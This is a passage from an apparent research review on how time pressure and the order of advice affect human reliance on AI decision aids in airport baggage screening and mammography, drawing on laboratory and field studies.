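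Participants took about 30 seconds per review without the time limit and about 20 seconds with it, leaving a third of their allowed time unused. Seeing a countdown may have made them hurry more than the limit required.

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separated the time for a first look from the time for considering the advice. Participants solved spatial problems and estimated quantities. They gave a first answer, saw an AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. Shortening the first look affected the two tasks differently. Giving people more time for the final decision made them more likely to follow the AI, though they generally kept their first answers.

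A shortage of time at the final stage may reduce reliance if the person has already answered, because keeping an answer takes no effort while changing it means thinking about why the aid disagrees. This fits the idea that hurried people stay near their starting point. It also helps explain why reliance per disagreement barely changed in Hua and colleagues' experiment, which put time pressure on the first look but not on the final decision.

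The pathologists' experiment resembles an advice-first design, although Rosbach and colleagues had collected unaided estimates two weeks earlier. When participants made their aided estimates, they saw the aid's number beside the image from the start, while the countdown was running. An increase in reliance under those conditions would agree with Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, but inconsistent unaided estimates could also have produced it.

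### Why luggage screening looks different

Rieger and Manzey concluded from their luggage experiments that an aid reduces the harm of time pressure only if its advice comes after the person's own assessment. Time pressure lowered performance with the aid when the advice came first, but they detected no such loss when it came second.

When Hua and colleagues cut the viewing time from 10 seconds to 2, their participants' accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points on first answers but only 2.2 points on final ones, although they switched to the advice in about the same share of disagreements. This suggests that the advice made up for part of the accuracy lost to time pressure. The same effect could explain the smaller loss among luggage participants who saw the advice second.

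The loss when advice comes first is harder to explain. Anchoring would keep hurried screeners closer to the aid's answer, and with a highly reliable aid that should have protected their performance. They may also have searched less because of the label, but in the 2021 experiment the aid did not detectably shorten hurried searches more than unhurried ones. The difference between the two orders is also uncertain, because Rieger and Manzey tested them in separate experiments.

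The kind of advice may matter as much as its timing. In the alien puzzles, the AI named a medicine and a reason, so a hurried person could check that one medicine without working through the rest. A "threat" label on a bag offers no such shortcut, because the screener still has to find the weapon. Giving advice first can therefore save much more time in one task than in another.

### Is there time for a first answer?

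The experiments with faces and luggage don't show how people perform when giving a first answer leaves them less time to look at the image. Hua and colleagues let people take as long as they liked to respond, and Rieger and Manzey's limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds applied only to inspecting the image.

The invented screener inspects four objects a second, so she needs five seconds for a bag of 20. If entering an answer, reading the advice and answering again takes 1.5 of those seconds, she can inspect only 14 objects. Searching in random order, she would reach 70% of the knives instead of all of them. The procedure would be worthwhile only if the aid prompted her to correct a large share of the extra misses.

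In Swaroop and colleagues' study, the timer ran during both answers. People who answered before seeing the advice took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41 and scored about the same on each. At those rates, they would complete about 22 puzzles and earn 17 points in a 20-minute shift, compared with 29 puzzles and 22 points for people who saw the advice first. Answering first reduced overreliance, but people got much less work done. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse a mistake is than leaving a case waiting.

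Asking people for their own judgement before showing them advice is more practical when each case takes minutes. Swaroop and colleagues note that the veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* took about as long with either order. A doctor who spends three minutes on a scan can record a provisional finding in little extra time, and can recheck the image if the aid disagrees. Requiring a screener with five seconds per bag to answer twice for every bag is hard to justify.

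Kokje and colleagues' procedure offers a compromise, because people had to answer again only when the aid disagreed with them, which happened on about 15% of pairs. If a second decision takes 1.5 seconds, asking for one on every case adds 25 minutes to 1,000 cases, while asking only after disagreements adds less than four minutes. The saving would be smaller with an aid that raises many false alarms. If the aid wrongly flags 27% of harmless bags, as in the 2021 luggage experiment, and the screener independently stops 15% of them, they will disagree on about a third of harmless bags.

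This procedure never prompts a second look when the person and the aid make the same mistake, which happened on 1.9% of all face pairs in Kokje and colleagues' experiment. Compared with when the advice appeared alongside the faces, participants were significantly less accurate on the pairs that the aid got wrong and significantly more accurate on the pairs that it got right. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, at 93.2% with this procedure and 92.3% with the advice alongside. Kokje and colleagues suggest delaying advice in high-risk work such as passport control and healthcare, and showing it at once where the risk is low and saving time matters more.

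Designers could also ask for a first answer only from people who tend to accept advice too readily. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who overrelied on advice in the first half of a session usually did so in the second half too. On hard puzzles under time pressure, these people scored about 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. Other people scored about the same either way and were faster with the advice first. This pattern comes from an exploratory analysis of the group that received a mixture of advice, so it needs to be tested again before anyone designs a screening system around it.

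## How far do the laboratory results apply in airports and hospitals?

Researchers studying time pressure and automated aids have mostly tested students or people recruited online. They usually put a target in half the images, timed each image separately and set no serious consequences for mistakes. Screeners and radiologists are professionally trained, rarely see targets and work through a queue, and their mistakes can mean a missed bomb or cancer. Some of these differences increase reliance on the aid, and others reduce it.

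| | Typical experiment | Workplace | Likely effect of the workplace on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Novices | Trained professionals | Lower, because their own judgement is better |
| Targets | In half the images | In very few | People follow alarms less, and trust the absence of an alarm more |
| Time | A countdown for each image | A queue, sometimes with a time limit as well | Higher if people want to clear the queue, lower if they can slow down for a hard case |
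| Mistakes | Little or no cost | Possibly deaths | People follow alarms more, and search more when there is no alarm |

### Professional skill

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 certified screeners with 31 students. Everyone searched 265 greyscale images of bags for guns and knives, with up to 20 seconds per image. Half the images contained a weapon. Half of each group had an aid, which they could set to frame the whole bag, frame the suspicious object or give no advice. The aid raised an alarm for every weapon, but it was right only 75% of the time because it also flagged harmless bags and sometimes framed the wrong object.

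The screeners were much better at telling the two kinds of bag apart, with an average sensitivity (d′) of 2.31 compared with 1.32 for the students. The aid significantly improved the students' sensitivity but not the screeners'. With only 15 people in each of the four groups, the difference between these two effects fell just short of statistical significance.

The screeners agreed with the aid more often than the students did. They answered "present" after 76% of its alarms and "absent" after 96% of its "no target" messages, compared with 58% and 88% for the students. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that the screeners were better at judging how reliable the aid was and used it to confirm their own decisions.

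A simpler explanation is that accurate people agree more with a fairly accurate aid even if they ignore it. The groups' average sensitivity and response criterion correspond to hit and false-alarm rates of about 80% and 7% for the screeners, and about 57% and 13% for the students. At these rates, a screener who ignored the aid would still agree with about 93% of its "no target" messages and two-thirds of its alarms, and a student with about 87% and half. Accuracy alone could therefore explain most of the difference between the groups.

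The screeners' figures also exclude three of the 15 who had the aid, because those three chose to work without its advice throughout. None of the students did this. So some professionals may avoid relying on an aid by switching it off, which people in most laboratory experiments cannot do.

The same time limit also put less pressure on the professional screeners, who rated the time pressure at 6.6 on average on a 20-point scale, compared with 11.9 for the students. A limit that makes novices depend on an aid may leave professionals with time to spare, so researchers would need shorter limits to put professionals under the same pressure.

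### Rare targets

*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes an experiment in which 71 professional screeners searched images without an aid for an hour on each of two days. On one day half the images contained a threat, and on the other one in eight did. When threats were rarer, the screeners detected a smaller share of them, stopped fewer harmless bags and decided faster. They knew in advance how common the threats would be, but their response criterion kept shifting during the first 20 minutes, so short experiments may end before people have fully adapted to rare targets.

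Far fewer than one in eight real bags contain a threat. To keep screeners alert and measure their performance, airports use software that inserts pictures of weapons and bombs into about 1–4% of the images of real bags. Airports also send people through checkpoints with hidden prohibited items. Buser analysed 1,194 of these covert tests at a European airport, in which screeners detected 79.5% of the items. Screeners who detected more of the inserted threats tended to do better in the covert tests.

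Hügli and colleagues tested how screeners use an aid when its targets are rare. They asked 100 professional screeners to search 384 images, of which 4.2% contained a bomb and another 8.3% a gun or a knife. Every weapon was hidden inside an electronic device, such as a laptop or a kettle. One group searched devices in separate trays without an aid. A second group did the same with an aid, and a third had the aid but searched devices still inside bags. Every group had 15 seconds per image, a limit that many airports use.

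The aid looked only for explosives. It put a red frame around 12 of the 16 bombs and also flagged 34 images without a weapon, so about one alarm in four was correct. The screeners knew the aid's hit and false-alarm rates.

| | Devices in trays | Devices inside bags |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms followed | 58% | 46% |
| False alarms followed | 13% | 8% |
| Bombs missed when the aid gave no alarm | 60% | 82% |
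| All bombs detected by screener and aid (calculated) | 54% | 39% |
| Bombs detected by the aid alone | 75% | 75% |

Screeners with the aid detected more bombs in trays than screeners without it, but they would have detected far more if they had sent every flagged item for a further search. An ideal screener would have done so, even though there were 34 false alarms for every 12 correct ones. At that ratio, searching a flagged item is worthwhile if missing a bomb is at least three times as bad as searching a harmless bag.

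Hügli and colleagues attribute the ignored alarms to a "cry-wolf" effect, in which people learn from false alarms to disregard correct ones. They attribute the failures to find unflagged bombs to overreliance. As they had predicted for difficult searches, both patterns were stronger when the devices were inside bags.

But screeners who couldn't recognise the bombs would produce both patterns even if the aid didn't influence them. They would see nothing suspicious and clear the bag, overruling a correct alarm or missing an unflagged bomb. No group searched for devices inside bags without the aid, so the 82% miss rate cannot show how much harm the aid did.

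A later experiment by some of the same researchers supports the idea that recognition matters. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 screeners with a different aid, which flagged 75% of bombs. The screeners detected 90–93% of all bombs, so even if they caught every flagged one, they must have caught at least 60% of those the aid missed. These bombs were not built into electronic devices, so their wires and other components were easier to recognise. Bombs also appeared more often, in 12% of images, and the screeners in the 2022 experiment may have been less experienced, since nearly half had worked for less than a year.

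The 2025 experiment also tested what happens when an aid marks the wrong place. One group saw false alarms only on images without a weapon, another saw them only on images with a gun or knife elsewhere in the bag, and a third saw both kinds. Screeners missed about 8 percentage points more knives when some of the marks were in the wrong place. In the group where every false alarm was of this kind, half of the knife images had a mark. If the marks didn't affect detection on the other half, they lowered it by about 16 points on the images where they appeared.

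People may stop searching after they have dealt with the marked object. A deadline could make this more likely, but Huegli and colleagues gave everyone the same 15 seconds, so their study can't show whether it does. Screeners followed far fewer incorrect alarms than correct ones, so they were still checking what the aid had marked.

### Queues and consequences

Buser provides some of the best evidence on hurried work at a real checkpoint. For four months, 22 screeners at an international airport could search images for up to an hour at a time, instead of the 20 minutes that EU rules normally allow. They worked in a room away from the checkpoint and could stop whenever they felt tired. The analysis covered 1,170 sessions, about 250,000 images and more than 6,000 inserted threats.

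The share of inserted threats that screeners detected fell during a session when they searched many images per minute, but stayed stable at low and average rates. The published coefficient for the interaction between search rate and time in the session has the opposite sign. This is probably a misprint, because the written results and discussion both describe a fall at high rates. An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, which Buser summarises, also found a fall only at high rates. Detection dropped by 2 percentage points when screeners searched more than 5.4 images per minute, or about one every 11 seconds.

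The screeners also sent fewer bags for a manual search as a session went on, and decided faster. Buser therefore thinks they were saving effort by requiring more evidence before stopping a bag, and compares this with earlier findings that people rely more on automation when their workload is high. But the study did not measure reliance on an aid, so it can't show whether screeners followed an aid more when they were busy.

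The researchers also did not control the number of images screened per minute, which depends on how many passengers arrive, how full their bags are and how fast the screener chooses to work. A careless screener will get through more images and miss more threats, even if nobody is hurrying her. An airport could test the effect of pace by slowing the conveyor belt at randomly chosen times while keeping the aid the same.

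There is even less evidence about how the consequences of errors affect reliance on aids. The possibility of letting a bomb onto a plane should make screeners follow more alarms and search more thoroughly when the aid gives no alarm. But a screener who stops too many harmless bags delays passengers and gives colleagues more work, and she will probably never see a real bomb. The daily disruption from false alarms could therefore influence her more than the possibility of a miss. Hügli and colleagues' participants could neither let a real bomb through nor delay passengers, so their reluctance to follow alarms may not match what they do at work.

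### Checkpoints in 2025 and 2026

Many airports are replacing their X-ray machines with computed tomography (CT) scanners, which produce a three-dimensional image of each bag. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2023) says the scanners' algorithms help officers detect explosives and other prohibited items, and that officers can rotate the images to examine suspicious objects. The agency had 1,162 CT scanners at 296 US airports by 6 July 2026, according to its figures quoted in AFAR's *TSA's New Security Scanners Could Mean Stricter Carry-On Size Limits*. Passengers in lanes with CT scanners can leave laptops and small containers of liquid in their bags.

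European airports are making similar changes. Euronews (2025) reports that airports such as Rome and Milan had installed new explosives detection systems that could let passengers carry larger containers of liquid. The European Commission had temporarily restricted this use in 2024 for technical reasons. The European Civil Aviation Conference, which tests security equipment, approved a solution in June 2025, but each manufacturer still had to submit its equipment for testing.

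The ECAC (2026) list of approved explosives detection systems has separate entries for different versions of the detection algorithm in the same scanner. An update could change how often an aid misses bombs or raises false alarms while the machine looks the same to the screener. A screener used to the old version might then trust the new one too much or too little.

Some airports now also use software to look for weapons and other prohibited items. Passenger Terminal Today's *Frankfurt Airport deploys APIDS software at checkpoints* reported in January 2026 that Frankfurt was using such software on more than 50 CT scanners. This arrangement is close to the one in the experiments, because the software makes recommendations and security staff make the final decisions.

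*Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* (Bielby, April 2026) reported that ECAC had certified a system for "alarm-only" screening, a term that usually means staff look only at images the software has flagged. Screeners who never see the unflagged bags can't catch what the software misses, and time pressure could affect only how they handle the alarms.

Hügli and colleagues recommend another way of removing a decision from the screener, which is to send every bag flagged for explosives to a further search, whatever the screener thinks of the alarm. Huegli and colleagues agree, but add that screeners should still inspect the images for weapons and for bombs that the aid has missed. In the 2022 experiment, searching every flagged bag would have guaranteed a further search for 75% of the bombs, including those whose alarms the screeners had overruled.

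The number of harmless bags staff must search depends on the aid's false-alarm rate. At a lane that screens 5.4 bags a minute, or 324 an hour, staff must search about 29 harmless bags an hour if the aid wrongly flags 9% of bags, and about 16 if it wrongly flags 5%. Huegli and colleagues expect CT systems to achieve false-alarm rates below 5%, and think airports could then search every flagged bag without extra staff.

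A three-dimensional image may also change how much time a screener needs. *Time on Task Effects during Interactive Visual Search* (Godwin, Liversedge and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with a total of 695 people. Those who could rotate and enlarge simulated bags were more accurate but slower than those who saw two fixed views. Under a time limit that suited the older machines, screeners could therefore lose part of the benefit of the new ones.

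Godwin and colleagues also report that, in earlier work by Hättenschwiler and colleagues, CT images improved professional screeners' detection of bombs only when an aid marked suspicious areas. If screeners depend on the marks to benefit from CT images, they may find it harder to notice when a mark is missing, but this is only a guess.

Results from one airport may not apply to all the others, because screeners' training varies. The European Commission's *2025 Annual Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EC) N° 300/2008* (2026) says that EU countries could still do more to standardise how they certify and recertify X-ray operators.

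### AI in breast cancer screening

A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women provides much stronger evidence about how an aid performs in real work. The researchers randomly assigned the women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, reports the full results.

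Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant. These cancers include those that both the AI and the radiologists missed, so they should have become more common if radiologists had relied on the AI so much that it did serious overall harm.

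The AI marked suspicious areas for radiologists and gave each examination a risk score, which helped determine whether one or two of them would read it. Interim results showed a 44% reduction in reading workload, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer. Reducing two readings per woman by 44% leaves an average of about 1.1, so the saving came mainly from fewer second readings rather than from faster reading of each mammogram.

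The trial therefore compared two ways of organising screening, so its results cannot separate the effect of the AI's advice from the effect of how it allocated the readings. The researchers also did not vary how much time the radiologists had. Although overall detection was higher, the radiologists may have become more likely to overlook cancers that the AI missed.

Studies show that wrong advice from an aid is a real risk for professionals. Huegli and colleagues summarise two analyses, by Alberdi and colleagues and by Kunar and colleagues, of radiologists who searched for breast cancer with an aid that marked suspicious places. The radiologists benefited when the mark was on the cancer, but less when it was somewhere else. Huegli and colleagues report that misplaced marks had larger effects in these analyses than in their own luggage experiment. The Nottingham study also found a large drop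 in detection for cancers that the AI had missed.

None of these mammography studies compared hurried with unhurried readers. The experiment with pathologists combined wrong advice with a countdown, but it could not establish whether the countdown made them accept the wrong advice more often. The evidence therefore shows that wrong advice can mislead medical professionals, but not how much time pressure adds to the problem.

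Radiologists could rely too heavily on the AI even without a deadline when the disease is rare, because someone who hardly ever sees the AI miss a cancer has little reason to doubt it. Hospitals could insert known cases into the normal workload, as airports do with pictures of weapons. If these included cancers that the AI had missed, hospitals could measure overreliance without waiting years for enough misses to occur in ordinary practice. They would need safeguards so that no test image affected a real patient's treatment.

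### More cases or more time

When an aid shortens easy cases, an employer can use the time saved to assign more cases or to allow longer for the difficult ones. Suppose a radiologist spends a minute on each of 100 scans, and an aid lets her read the 80 least suspicious in half a minute each. The 40 minutes saved would let her read about 67 more scans of the same mix, or spend three minutes instead of one on each of the other 20.

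Asking for more cases does not by itself create time pressure. In the example, the radiologist would read 167 scans in 100 minutes but spend as long on each suspicious scan as before. Pressure arises if the hospital expects the aid to save her more time than it does. She would then have to hurry through the suspicious scans too, or accept the aid's advice on the others without looking properly.

The Swedish trial supports using an aid to read more women's mammograms with the same staff. If each woman needs 44% fewer readings, the same number of readings can cover about 79% more women without any radiologist reading faster. But the trial provides no evidence for shortening each reading. Radiologists in the small CT study made more major misses at double speed, and when Buser's screeners worked at a high rate, they detected fewer inserted threats as a session went on.

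Airports have already used aids to handle more passengers. European rules allow travellers to leave electronic devices in their bags when the checkpoint has an advanced enough explosives detector. This speeds up queues but makes bags harder to search. Hügli and colleagues found that screeners with the same aid detected fewer bombs when the devices stayed inside. The screeners also took longer over images without a weapon, which offset part of the time that passengers saved at the belt.

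The case for giving people more time on hard images is mostly indirect. In the Swedish trial, a second radiologist also read the mammograms that the AI rated as highest risk, and overall detection rose. Adding a second reader is similar to giving one radiologist longer, but the second reader can also notice something that the first would have missed however long she looked. Godwin and colleagues' participants were slower and more accurate when they could rotate the bags, but that was because they had better views as well as more time.

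Longer searches do not always help. Screeners in the 2022 experiment took more time over devices in bags and still missed most of the bombs that the aid had not flagged. If a screener can't recognise a bomb inside a laptop, training her or taking the laptop out of the bag may help more than giving her another ten seconds.

Breaks seem to be a poor substitute for a slower pace. In Buser's laboratory experiment, screeners who worked for an hour without a break detected threats as well as those who rested for 10 minutes after every 20, but reported more distress. At the airport, detection declined during longer sessions only when screeners were working at a high rate.

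Giving more time only to the scans that an aid flags as suspicious has another problem. A radiologist can use that time to catch the aid's false alarms, but the cancers it misses are in the scans that she now reads in half a minute. A hospital could reserve some of the saved time for full readings of randomly chosen low-risk scans. With five of the 40 minutes saved, she could read ten of the 80 low-risk scans at her old speed. This would protect few patients directly, but over many thousands of scans it could show how often the aid and a hurried reader miss the same cancer.
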